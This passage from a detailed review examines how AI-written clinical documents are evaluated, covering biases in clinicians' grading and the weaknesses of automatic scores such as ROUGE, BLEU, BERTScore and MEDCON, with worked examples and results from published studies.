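Williams and colleagues report what looks like strong evidence that clinicians favour human writing. They calculated how much each grader favoured answers from its own "family". A model grader's family is the models from the same developer's line, and the Rwandan clinicians' family is other humans. The clinicians' odds ratio was 2.65, higher than any the paper gives for a model grader. If half of all other answers reached a certain score, this ratio would mean that 73% of the human-written answers reached it.

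Yet the same clinicians scored all five models above local clinicians on every criterion, according to Rutunda and colleagues, who first published the scores. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points out of 5. A plain comparison of human and model answers would therefore give an odds ratio below 1.

The figure of 2.65 must come from some adjusted comparison, but the paper's main text does not specify the adjustment. Adjusting for length alone could not produce it, although this would favour the clinicians, who wrote shorter answers, because raters slightly preferred longer ones. Each additional standard deviation of length multiplied the odds of a higher score by only 1.20, so the clinicians' answers would have to be more than five standard deviations shorter to cancel a preference of 2.65. Because one answer in six was human, the two groups' average lengths cannot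 differ by more than about 2.7 standard deviations.

A comparison with the model graders would fit better. Suppose clinicians give human answers 3.7 and model answers 4.4, while model graders give the same answers 3.0 and 4.5. Both groups prefer the models' answers, but the clinicians' preference is weaker by 0.8 points. A statistical model that estimates each answer's quality from all the graders together would treat that difference as a lean towards humans. The two groups may also have been miscoded. Reversing them would turn 2.65 into 0.38, which matches the direction of the raw scores, but nothing in the paper shows that this happened.

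Until the adjustment is clear, the odds ratio is not good evidence that clinicians prefer answers by humans. Williams and colleagues write in their summary that human judges tended to prefer responses by fellow humans, but this is hard to reconcile with the scores. Models also scored higher than clinicians in a second African study, *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, from Kenya. The models were very likely to score 4 or more in most domains, whereas clinicians reached that level only for relevance to the local context and freedom from demographic bias.

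The Kenyan result also shows why a preference for human answers may not be bias. If local clinicians know better which drugs a rural clinic stocks, their advice on that point deserves a higher grade. We cannot tell from the Rwandan data whether the preference reflects bias or a real difference in quality, because nobody tested the same text with different stated authors. Neither Rwandan paper describes blinding, and the same official at Butaro District Hospital recruited both the general practitioners who wrote answers and the clinicians who graded them, so some graders may have recognised a colleague's style.

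### Grading one's own writing

Clinicians who grade their own writing may recognise it, or may favour it because it suits their taste. Phadke and colleagues had four radiologists each grade three versions of the impression (the radiologist's own, Rad AI's and GPT-4.1's) for 50 of that radiologist's past CT reports. The radiologists did not know which version was which, and at least six months had passed since the last of the scans.

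Radiologists chose their own impressions over Rad AI's more often than the reverse, by 9 percentage points (p = 0.07). Three independent radiologists showed no clear preference, choosing Rad AI's impressions more often by 1.3 points (p = 0.78).

This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The published percentages imply that the radiologists who wrote the originals chose their own version 105 times, Rad AI's 87 times and GPT-4.1's 8 times. The study used a test meant for two separate samples, but each vote for one version was also a vote against the others. A simple test of 105 against 87 gives a p-value of about 0.19. The independent radiologists chose the original 102 times, Rad AI's version 105 times and GPT-4.1's 33 times. The difference between the two groups in how often they preferred the original to Rad AI's version could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.28).

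The completeness scores are better evidence of bias. Radiologists gave their own impressions 2.87 out of 3 and Rad AI's 2.74 (p = 0.0016), while independent radiologists gave them 2.73 and 2.66, a difference that could be due to chance. Vanity may explain the radiologists' preference for their own impressions, but they had also already decided that the findings they included mattered, so they would naturally see a version without one of them as incomplete.

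The comparison also makes it hard to tell whether radiologists prefer their own writing, because Rad AI had trained its model on two to five years of each radiologist's reports. If the model learned a radiologist's habits, that radiologist may have liked its version for the same reasons as the original. Authors picked the GPT-4.1 version in 4% of cases and independent radiologists in 14%, so the authors may have preferred their own style, whether they or the model had written the text. With only seven radiologists, individual taste could also explain the difference.

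Studies can easily avoid having clinicians grade their own texts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, three clinicians graded each pair of summaries, and none of them had written the underlying notes or the human summary. The drawback is that the authors, who know what they meant, are excluded from the grading.

### Length, fluency and warmth

Raters may grade a long answer higher because it looks thorough, which is a bias if the extra length adds nothing useful. But longer answers often leave out less. Rutunda and colleagues thought their raters favoured the models' structured, comprehensive answers over the clinicians' brief ones. The general practitioners' answers scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including what was important, which is consistent with real omissions in the short answers.

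Answer length has a small measured effect on clinicians' grades. The Rwandan odds ratio of 1.20 means that if half of average-length answers reach a certain score, about 55% of answers one standard deviation longer will reach it. *The Unreliable Judges* compared 71 human experts with six models as graders and found no correlation between the experts' scores and answer length.

Some readers dislike longer text. GPT-4.1's radiology impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for those written by radiologists, and radiologists gave the longer ones much lower marks for conciseness. Oncologists rated the longer ones slightly clearer, no more useful, and slightly less harmful if wrong. In a direct choice, radiologists strongly preferred the shorter impressions, while oncologists had no clear preference. These preferences could differ without either group being biased.

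Fluency and warmth bias a clinician's grades when they raise the score for accuracy. A rubric can reasonably reward both qualities, since a clear summary is easier to use and a kind tone is part of a good reply to a worried patient. A team could test for this bias by giving one group of raters a plain version and another group a warmer or more polished version with the same facts, then comparing the accuracy scores. Without this comparison, the team cannot tell whether a polished text scored well because of its facts or its style.

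### Errors that look right

The most dangerous bias is a tendency to let through errors that fit the surrounding text. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that measured this bias in a paediatric emergency department. The trial randomized 153 children to ordinary discharge documents, assembled from templates, or to documents that an open-weight language model drafted and doctors then edited. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

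Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). The samples are small, so the true shares could be about 61% to 93% for unsupported additions and 13% to 48% for wrongly expanded abbreviations, but these ranges do not overlap.

The difference makes sense, because an invented follow-up appointment stands out to a doctor who knows that nobody arranged one. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it appears where the doctor expects a medical term. For example, "OM" can mean otitis media (an ear infection) or osteomyelitis (a bone infection), and a feverish child could have either.

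These doctors were finishing their own paperwork, so a rater with a rubric and more time would probably catch more errors. Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the final records as seriously consequential. But with 58 records from AI drafts, the rule of three only shows that fewer than about 5% of such records would contain a serious discrepancy.

If raters have the same weakness, they will misjudge both the kinds and the number of errors a system makes. In this trial, the two error types were equally common in the drafts, but someone who counted only the errors that doctors corrected would find 18 additions and 6 wrong expansions, and might tell the developer to work on the additions.

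Adding a second or third rater may not help much either. If each rater catches 27% of wrong expansions and they miss them independently, three raters will together catch about 62%. If all three miss the same expansions because those look right to any doctor, they will still catch only 27%. The true figure is probably in between. The first annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study also tended to pass faulty work, including many faulty sections.

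### How much blinding hides

Removing a text's source label prevents bias about the source only if raters cannot work out the source from the style. How often they can work it out depends on the texts.

In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three surgeons correctly identified 73% of AI texts and 92% of human ones, and gave the human texts better marks. The study used early tools such as ChatGPT-3.5, but all three surgeons mistook the ChatGPT-4.0 text for human writing. In *Confidence without consensus*, which used newer models, eight urologists read 60 research abstracts. They recognised 62.4% of the human abstracts and 49.3% of the AI ones, including only 40% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

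How a model is instructed affects whether clinicians suspect AI as much as the choice of model does. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 clinicians read AI-written case descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. They suspected AI in 77.8% of the descriptions written from a simple request, but in 14.7% of those written with the study's full method. They also gave higher quality ratings to the versions that looked less like AI. If a model is carelessly instructed, clinicians in a blinded study may therefore still suspect that its text is AI-written.

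Some tests of blinding are too weak to show that it worked. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) had 32 experienced clinicians each compare five AI-written case reports with published ones. Most of them identified the AI report in no more than three of the five pairs, and the paper concludes that they could not consistently tell them apart. But a clinician who can identify the AI report 60% of the time would also get three or fewer pairs right in about two thirds of such tests.

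Raters who misidentify the source of a text can still be biased by what they believe it is. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians compared diagnostic discussions by an AI called CaBot with those physicians had written for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified the source correctly in 26% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. They seem to have noticed differences in style and drawn the wrong conclusion. One physician praised CaBot's "human speech patterns" and found "AI speech patterns" in the human's text. The physicians also gave CaBot higher scores. If they favour human writing, mistaking CaBot's text for a physician's may have raised its scores.

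Teams can ask raters to guess the source after grading, as *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* did, and report the guesses. The guesses show whether blinding worked, although a rater's grade may influence the guess. Giving all versions the same layout and a similar length also helps hide the source, but it is unsuitable if the hospital wants to compare layout or length.

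### Random order and planted errors

A rater who reads two summaries of the same chart knows the chart better by the second summary, and may find more errors in that summary. Randomizing the order prevents one system from always being second, but it does not remove the effect from individual comparisons. It also cannot prevent a rater from learning, over dozens of cases, that the wordy version always comes from the same model.

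Planting known errors in the texts lets the team measure what share of errors raters miss, which blinding and random order cannot do. If raters catch 60% of the planted errors and report 12 other errors, the texts probably contain about 20 errors that weren't planted. The paediatric trial shows why the team has to make this correction separately for each type of error. If the team plants only invented facts, it may measure a detection rate of 82% and wrongly apply it to abbreviations, where the rate could be 27%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, and the team must keep the altered texts out of real charts.

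### Raters' ties to the developer

Developers often organize the grading of their own systems. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for blinded comparisons by doctors and demonstrates it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two medical models from John Snow Labs. Doctors preferred the smaller John Snow Labs model's summaries for factuality in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 25%.

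Three of the paper's four authors worked at John Snow Labs, and the fourth was at George Mason University. The conflict-of-interest statement reads "None declared". The paper describes the doctors who graded the text as "externally hired", as "employees of our organization", and later as external contractors who had worked with the company before. Whichever description is right, the doctors were not independent of the developer, and they also prepared the test cases.

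Kocaman and colleagues hid which model had written each answer, shuffled the order, trained raters to be aware of bias and chose doctors who had not seen the models' output before. However, the company had trained its models to be brief, which could have made their answers recognisable after a few cases. Conciseness was also one of the three grading criteria, so even blinded raters had to reward a quality the company had aimed for.

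The doctors hardly agreed about factuality. For a single rater's choices between the smaller model and GPT-4o, the ICC was −0.095 or 0.143, depending on the form used. Random disagreement alone would not produce a lead of 47% to 25%, because it would favour each model about equally. The doctors may have favoured the company's model for its factuality, its brevity or out of loyalty, and the study's design cannot separate these explanations. Kocaman and colleagues suggest fully independent audit teams for future studies.

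Independent raters would solve only part of the problem, because the developer may still choose the cases, write the rubric and analyse the results. According to the funding statement in Phadke and colleagues' radiology paper, Rad AI had no role in clinical scoring or data interpretation. But everyone listed as doing the statistical analysis was affiliated with Rad AI, and all the authors, including the company's employees, are listed as interpreting the data. A hospital that wants an independent result has to choose the cases and rubric itself, recruit raters with no stake in the product, and have someone outside the company analyse the raters' original scores.

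## Measures that compare wording and meaning

Researchers have long proposed computed scores as objective substitutes for clinicians' grades, because tiredness and beliefs about who wrote the text cannot influence a computed score. Most of these scores measure how similar the AI text is to a human-written reference text, using methods from research on machine translation and news summaries. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) found 18 earlier studies of AI-written notes and similar clinical documents, of which 13 used automatic measures, typically one called ROUGE.

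### Counting shared words

ROUGE counts the words, or short sequences of words, that the AI text shares with the reference text. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. The formulas for ROUGE-1 are:

precision = shared words / words in the AI text

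recall = shared words / words in the reference text

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low recall means the AI text lacks many of the reference's words, which may point to omissions. Low precision means the AI text has many words the reference lacks, which may point to hallucinations. F1 is high only if recall and precision are both high.

Suppose a radiologist's reference text is "No evidence of pulmonary embolism", meaning the scan shows no blood clot in the lungs. One model writes "Evidence of pulmonary embolism", which is false. All four of its words are in the reference, so precision is 1. It contains four of the reference's five words, so recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. Another model writes "CT shows no PE", which is correct, since PE is a common abbreviation for pulmonary embolism. It shares only the word "no" with the reference, so precision is 0.25, recall is 0.2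 and F1 is 0.22.

BLEU mainly measures precision. It calculates the share of the AI text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a separate share for each length. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the AI text is shorter than the reference. METEOR, a related measure, also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches.

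| AI text | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evidence of pulmonary embolism" (false) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| "CT shows no PE" (correct) | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The false statement would lower the score even less in a longer document. If a model copies a 300-word reference but leaves out one word, ROUGE-1 is 0.998, whether the missing word is "no" or "the".

Word overlap made more sense when programs built summaries by copying sentences from the source, because a copied sentence either appears in the reference or doesn't. Current models write new sentences, so the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) lists ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, for discharge summaries with the comment "Acknowledge but do not recommend".

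### Matching word vectors

BERTScore is designed to handle rewording. A language model called BERT converts each word, or part of a word, into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the word's meaning and the words around it. BERTScore then compares every vector in one text with every vector in the other. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

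Let the reference text have *m* words with vectors *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, and the AI text *n* words with vectors *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, all scaled to length 1. The cosine is then the product *r*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ, and the formulas are:

recall = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (*r*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ)

precision = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (*r*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To calculate recall, the program matches each word of the reference to the most similar word in the AI text and averages the similarities. To calculate precision, it matches each word of the AI text to the reference in the same way.

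The similarities used here for the embolism example are invented but plausible. In the false sentence, the four shared words match at 0.95 rather than 1 because the missing "no" slightly changes the context, so precision is 0.95. The best match for "no" is 0.50, which lowers recall to 0.86 and gives an F1 of 0.90. In the correct sentence, "no" matches at 0.90, "PE" matches "embolism" at 0.80, "shows" matches "evidence" at 0.60 and "CT" matches "pulmonary" at 0.50, so precision is 0.70. If the best matches for "pulmonary" and "of" are 0.70 and 0.40, recall is 0.68 and F1 is 0.69.

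The correct sentence does much better under BERTScore than under ROUGE, but the false one still scores higher. BERTScore counts "PE" and "embolism" as similar, but the word that reverses the meaning is still only one of five, so it has little effect on the score.

Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, tried giving medical terms twice the weight of other words. A wrong drug name then lowers the score more, but a missing "no" could matter less by comparison, unless the program's medical vocabulary includes negations.

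The model behind BERTScore can also process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. In one collection that Ben Abacha and colleagues used, 31% of the summaries were longer than that. If the program cuts off the rest, it may never compare the plan, which is prone to errors and usually comes last. To avoid this, the team split long texts into overlapping segments and joined the resulting vectors.

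### Learned scores and edit distance

A learned score comes from a model trained on graded text. BLEURT, for instance, takes the reference and the AI text as input and predicts the grade a person would give.

Ben Abacha and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, made a clinical version from 6,367 visits in family medicine and orthopaedics. Reviewers had marked the errors in the notes, and the team converted these marks into a quality score for each section of a note:

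quality = 1 − (weighted errors / length of the longer text)

Critical errors, lesser errors, and spelling or style mistakes each had their own weight. This improves on counting words because the model can in principle learn that some mistakes are worse than others. But dividing by length means one critical error lowers a long section's score much less than a short section's.

Edit distance is much simpler. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Ignoring capitals, it takes three edits to turn the reference into "Evidence of pulmonary embolism", because only "No" and the space after it have to be deleted. "CT shows no PE" is 19 characters shorter than the reference, so it needs at least 19 edits.

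### How well the scores track clinicians

One example can show that a measure fails, but not how often. To find out, researchers ask clinicians to grade a set of texts, then calculate the correlation between those grades and the measure's scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the grades and scores put the texts in the same order, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

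Moramarco and colleagues did this for visit notes. Five general practitioners listened to 57 mock consultations from the public PriMock set, which the Tortus team later used for its transcripts. For each consultation, they corrected five notes, four by models and one by the consulting doctor, without knowing that a person had written any of them. They also listed every omission and incorrect statement. The work took each of them about 30 hours.

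The team then compared 18 automatic measures with the clinicians' results. Levenshtein distance did at least as well as BERTScore. One possible reason is that missing text has to be typed in, which increases both the edit distance and the time clinicians spend editing. Editing time had a rank correlation of 0.781 with the number of omissions, but only 0.599 with the number of incorrect statements.

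The study also found that the number of sentences in a note had a rank correlation of 0.413 with the time it took to correct. Moramarco and colleagues point out that a measure with a lower correlation is less useful than counting sentences. Few later studies report the correlation for length, so a correlation of 0.4 can look like evidence that a program measures quality when it may only be measuring length.

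Ben Abacha and colleagues tested 21 measures on seven sets of notes and summaries, and the best measure changed from set to set. On 400 short summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, an average of BERTScore, ROUGE-1 recall and a score built on medical concepts had the strongest correlation with omissions (−0.71). Summaries with higher scores tended to have fewer omissions. The strongest correlation with hallucinations was only −0.46. On 54 longer notes, plain ROUGE scores did best for most criteria, including hallucinations.

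Two features of the study make the strong correlation of −0.71 look better than it is. The team chose the 21 measures from more than 50 partly because they had done well on this set. The annotators also defined the omission rate as the share of the reference text's facts that the AI text left out. The computed scores used the same reference, so neither the rate nor the scores would reflect the omission of a fact that the reference's author had forgotten. A clinician who checks the AI text against the source record would notice that omission, so the scores could correlate less strongly with that clinician's grades.

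The results for generated diagnoses were far worse. For *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (2024), Croxford, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 suggest diagnoses from 186 hospital progress notes. The measures compared its suggestions with the diagnoses listed in each note's plan, which the model did not receive. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.113 with the human scores for diagnostic accuracy. The best of the ten measures, a version of BERTScore trained on medical terminology, reached 0.185, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

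The clinical version of BLEURT had a correlation of −0.176, so better diagnoses tended to get slightly lower scores. Its developers had trained it on sections of visit notes, and that training evidently did not carry over to short lists of diagnoses. The task, listing possible diagnoses, was also hard for any similarity measure. A human grader would give credit for a sensible diagnosis that the treating physicians had not written down, but a comparison with the plan would not.

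These three studies tested models that are now old, and weak models make errors that are easier to detect. The most recent of the four comparisons is *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026). It tested seven models on 25 questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, which are rare diseases of the lymph vessels. Three specialists rated the accuracy of all 175 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one.

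Instead of writing reference texts, the team used the answers by GPT-4, which the specialists had rated highest, with a mean of 4.77. The remaining 150 answers gave these rank correlations with the specialists' mean ratings:

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.240 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.325 |
| BLEU | 0.361 |
| BERTScore | 0.406 |

If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, BERTScore's correlation of 0.406 with the specialists' scores means that it ranks two randomly chosen answers in the same order as the specialists about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4, grading with the same reference answers, reached a correlation of 0.758, which corresponds to agreement on about 78% of pairs.

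Disagreement among the specialists cannot explain the low correlations. Their ICC was 0.852 for a single rater, so by the Spearman-Brown formula the mean of three ratings had a reliability of about 0.95. A perfect measure of accuracy could have reached a correlation with that mean of about 0.97, the square root of the reliability.

The measures were not much better at ranking whole models, which is what developers mostly use them for.

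| Model | Specialists' mean rating | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.53 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | 3.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2 | 3.40 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.95 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.93 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2.64 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

METEOR ranks DeepSeek, which the specialists rated last, above Mistral, which they rated second. BERTScore gives Llama 3.2 the same score as Mistral, although the specialists rated Llama half a point lower. All six models score between 0.84 and 0.88 on BERTScore, so someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that the models were about equally good.

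Even these correlations probably flatter the measures because, as in the PDSQI-9 study, the texts varied widely in quality.

### When the reference is the clinician's edited draft

In daily use there is usually no separate reference text, because the AI is meant to save someone from writing one. Many hospitals therefore compare the AI draft with the version the clinician signed or sent. The formulas are the same, but the result measures how much the clinician changed the draft.

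*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* uses ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, the single-word version of BLEU, in this way. It also includes separate analyses that use a BLEU-1 cutoff of 0.1 to identify drafts that clinicians may have opened by accident and then replaced almost entirely.

ROUGE F1 is easy to misread as the share of a draft that clinicians kept. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology in an outpatient setting*, a 2026 trial, compared 21 AI notes with their final versions and found a median ROUGE F1 of 0.58, which it interpreted as clinicians using 58% of the AI text verbatim. But suppose a clinician keeps every word of a 100-word draft and adds 145 words. Precision, the share of the draft that was kept, is 1. Recall, the share of the final note that came from the draft, is 100/245, or 0.41, and F1 is 0.58. If the clinician instead kept 58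 words of the draft and replaced the other 42, F1 would also be about 0.58. To measure how much of the draft clinicians kept, the trial should have reported precision.

Comparing drafts with the messages clinicians send gives no meaningful score for drafts they ignore. In *Poetic or Prosaic*, a study of draft replies to patients, the drafts that clinicians used had a BLEU of 0.49, a ROUGE-L of 0.60 and a BERTScore above 0.9 when compared with the messages sent. BERTScore also correlated strongly with physicians' feedback on effectiveness and safety. These figures leave out the drafts that clinicians rejected, which were presumably worse.

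The share of drafts that clinicians reject can be very large. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts. They used only 2.6% with little or no editing, measured by a form of edit distance that counts swapping two neighbouring characters as one edit. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that estimates how much editing a draft would need, which could in principle cover the rejected drafts too.

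### The Duke framework

Hong, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) at Duke University tried to combine several measures, each for a different quality. Their paper, *Application of unified health large language model evaluation framework to In-Basket message replies*, divides quality into five aspects: linguistic quality, efficiency, content integrity, trustworthiness and usefulness. For these aspects, the framework pairs questions for human reviewers with measures that a program can compute.

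The team applied it to a feature of Epic's electronic health record that uses GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician can start from the draft or from a blank page. According to Hu and colleagues, the human criteria were relevance, factuality, completeness, coherence, clarity, brevity and toxicity. The program computed seven measures:

| Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | How predictable the wording is to a language model; lower values suggest more fluent text |
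| DiscoScore | How coherently one sentence follows from another |
| Flesch reading ease | Length of sentences and words |
| Compression ratio | Length of one text relative to another |
| Keyword matching | Whether chosen terms appear in the draft |
| ROUGE-N recall | Share of the reference's word sequences that appear in the draft |
| BERT toxicity | Likelihood that the text contains insulting or pejorative language |

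Most of these measures concern the form of a reply. Suppose a draft tells a patient, "You can safely take ibuprofen with your warfarin." This advice is dangerous because the combination can cause serious bleeding, but the sentence is fluent, short, polite and easy to read, and contains the right keywords. If the clinician's reply is "You cannot safely take ibuprofen with your warfarin", the draft contains seven of its eight words, which gives a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.88.

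Hong and colleagues developed and tested the human criteria on 243 pairs of messages and drafts, with one clinician as reviewer. They found the drafts fluent and clear, with minimal toxicity, but weaker in coherence and completeness. Most were usable with minor edits, though their reliability varied with the type of message. According to Axios' *Duke researchers examine AI safety in a health care setting* (2025), some drafts left out critical information, and clinicians had to edit these heavily.

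Hong and colleagues compared computed scores with clinicians' judgments, using 42 messages from clinicians who were piloting the feature. The data included each clinician's decision whether to use the draft, and the final reply. They describe the correlation between the scores and these decisions as strong, and think the scores could reduce human effort.

Forty-two messages are too few to establish this. If the correlation were 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.83. Part of the correlation may also be automatic. Hu and colleagues report that the study judged relevance by how well drafts matched clinicians' replies. A reply that starts from a draft normally keeps some of its words, so the overlap will be higher for drafts that clinicians used, whatever their quality. The review also marks the study down on two of five quality criteria: whether the sample was representative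 and whether the analysis accounted for other influences on the result.

Clinicians' edits to a draft and their decision to use it are only weak evidence that the draft is safe. To support replacing reviewers, measures that compare wording and meaning would have to correlate with the omissions and factual errors that a careful reviewer finds.

Hong and colleagues conclude that automated evaluations "are not ready to fully replace qualitative human evaluations". They propose using automated evaluations alongside human review, to monitor a system in use and to check new versions after people have evaluated the original. Michael Pencina, a co-author and Duke Health's chief data scientist, told Axios that the team wanted efficient measures that a hospital could run continuously.

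Running the program after an update is a sensible way to catch some problems, such as replies that have doubled in length or become much harder to read. It will show these the same day, at almost no cost. It is poorly suited to catching rare but dangerous errors. Suppose that after an update, one summary in a hundred loses a "no" from its 300 words. If the summaries otherwise matched their references, the average ROUGE-1 would fall by less than 0.0001, and nobody would notice.

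Duke's second framework, SCRIBE, relies less on such scores. Duke Health's *Duke University Sets New National Standard for Safe, Scalable AI in Health Care* describes how it combines expert review, automatic scoring and simulated difficult cases to evaluate AI scribes. Axios reports that the scribes' notes were generally fluent and clear, but that performance dropped significantly when a conversation involved new drugs. Fluency scores alone would probably have missed this drop.

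### In what sense a computed score is unbiased

A computed score avoids the random error that makes two clinicians, or one clinician on two days, grade the same text differently. The same version of the program always gives the same score to the same two texts. Labels showing who wrote a text also cannot affect the score unless someone includes them in the program's input.

An automatic measure can be consistently biased even though it gives the same score on every run. The squared error of averaged grades is *b*² + *s*²/*k*, where *b* is the bias, *s* is the random error in a single grade, and *k* is the number of grades averaged. Repeating the computation adds no random error, so *s* is zero, but *b* can be large. For example, ROUGE-1 gives "CT shows no PE" a score of 0.22 on every run.

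Unlike a clinician's strictness, this bias towards the reference's wording does not cancel out when a hospital compares two systems, because ROUGE gives a lower score only to the system whose wording differs. If the physician who wrote a hospital's reference summaries uses "no evidence of", a model that also uses that phrase will score higher than an equally accurate model that writes "negative for". In the rare disease study, the references were GPT-4's answers, so the measures favoured models that write like GPT-4.

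The score also depends on what the reference's author chose to include. Suppose the reference has 100 words. One AI summary contains all of them plus 50 words of correct and useful information, for a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.80. Another leaves out 20 of the 100 words, adds nothing, and scores 0.89. The incomplete summary scores higher because ROUGE-1 F1 penalizes added words even when the information is correct and useful.

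Clinicians in the study by Moramarco and colleagues found an average of 3.9 omissions and 1.3 incorrect statements in the consulting doctors' own notes. Some of these were matters of taste. When the lead clinician checked two of the doctors' notes, the supposed errors in one turned out to be reasonable inferences. This supports the team's doubt that a consultation has a single correct note, but automatic scoring against a single reference assumes that it does.

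Similarity scores can penalize AI text for being better than the reference. Hu and colleagues describe a small study by Liu and colleagues in which four primary care physicians rated replies to ten patient messages. The physicians rated GPT-4's replies highest and the healthcare providers' replies significantly lower. But the older GPT-3.5's replies had the highest BERTScore when measured against the providers' replies.

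Adding references helps with only part of the problem. If a second radiologist had written "CT shows no PE" and the program used the better of the two matches, the correct sentence would score 1, but the false sentence would still score 0.89 because it resembles the first reference. Each extra reference also takes clinicians' time, which these measures are meant to save.

Learned scores can also inherit bias from the people who graded the training examples. If those reviewers tended to overlook wrongly expanded abbreviations, as the doctors in Yesil's trial did, a model trained on their grades would learn to give text containing these errors good scores. Because the model would repeat this bias exactly, the team could easily mistake its consistency for accuracy.

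Even the repeatability of these measures depends on details that papers do not always report. BERTScore can produce its vectors with different language models, and Ben Abacha and colleagues chose one that agreed better with human judgments than the default. Scores produced with different models therefore cannot be compared.

A hospital can test a measure for these faults before relying on it. A clinician writes two versions of each of several reference texts, one that rewords the text without changing its meaning and one that keeps most of the wording but reverses a fact or changes a dose. If the false versions score higher than the reworded ones, as they do in the embolism example, the measure is unfit for finding errors in that kind of document.

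## Measures that check clinical facts

A missing "no" barely changes a word-overlap score because it is one word among hundreds. Other measures use a program to turn each text into a set of facts and compare the two sets, so a wrong statement counts as one fact out of perhaps ten or twenty.

### Precision and recall of facts

Suppose a hospital note contains five facts and a model's summary contains four:

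| Fact in the note | Fact in the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had pneumonia | The patient had pneumonia | Match |
| She took doxycycline | She took doxycycline | Match |
| She had no fever at discharge | She had no fever at discharge | Match |
| She needs another chest X-ray in six weeks | She needs another chest X-ray in two weeks | False |
| She is allergic to penicillin | | Missing |

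Three of the summary's four facts are correct, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. The note contains five facts, and the summary conveys only those three, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1, calculated the same way as for words, is 0.67. Unsupported statements lower precision, and omissions lower recall. The wrong X-ray date lowers both, because the summary includes a false date and omits the true one.

F1 depends on what the program counts as a match. If it ignores dates, the two X-ray entries match and F1 rises to 0.89, although the patient would still come back four weeks early.

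Recall also requires a list of the facts that belong in the summary. A program can check precision directly against the source record, but recall measured against all of a long record would be very low even for a good summary. Many fact-based measures therefore take the list of facts from a reference text.

### Shared medical concepts

MEDCON compares the medical concepts in the AI note with those in the reference note (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023, *ACI-BENCH*). It searches both notes for terms in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large American vocabulary that groups the different names of a medical concept under one code. It keeps the concepts from certain groups, such as disorders, drugs, anatomy and devices, and calculates F1 from the two sets.

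If the program recognises "PE" as pulmonary embolism, "CT shows no PE" fully matches the reference "No evidence of pulmonary embolism", a match that ROUGE did not detect. But the false sentence "Evidence of pulmonary embolism" also fully matches the reference, because MEDCON ignores whether a text affirms or denies a concept. It also ignores how concepts relate to each other, so a note that wrongly attributes a father's heart attack to the patient contains the same concepts as one that records the family history correctly.

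Yim and colleagues tested several ways of producing notes on 40 role-played visits. Two of their simplest methods reused existing text as the note. One used the transcript of the conversation, and the other used the note from the most similar visit in the training set, which concerned a different patient.

| Text submitted as the note | ROUGE-1 | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|
| Note written by GPT-4 | 51.8 | 57.8 |
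| Whole transcript | 32.8 | 55.7 |
| Another patient's note | 43.9 | 33.3 |

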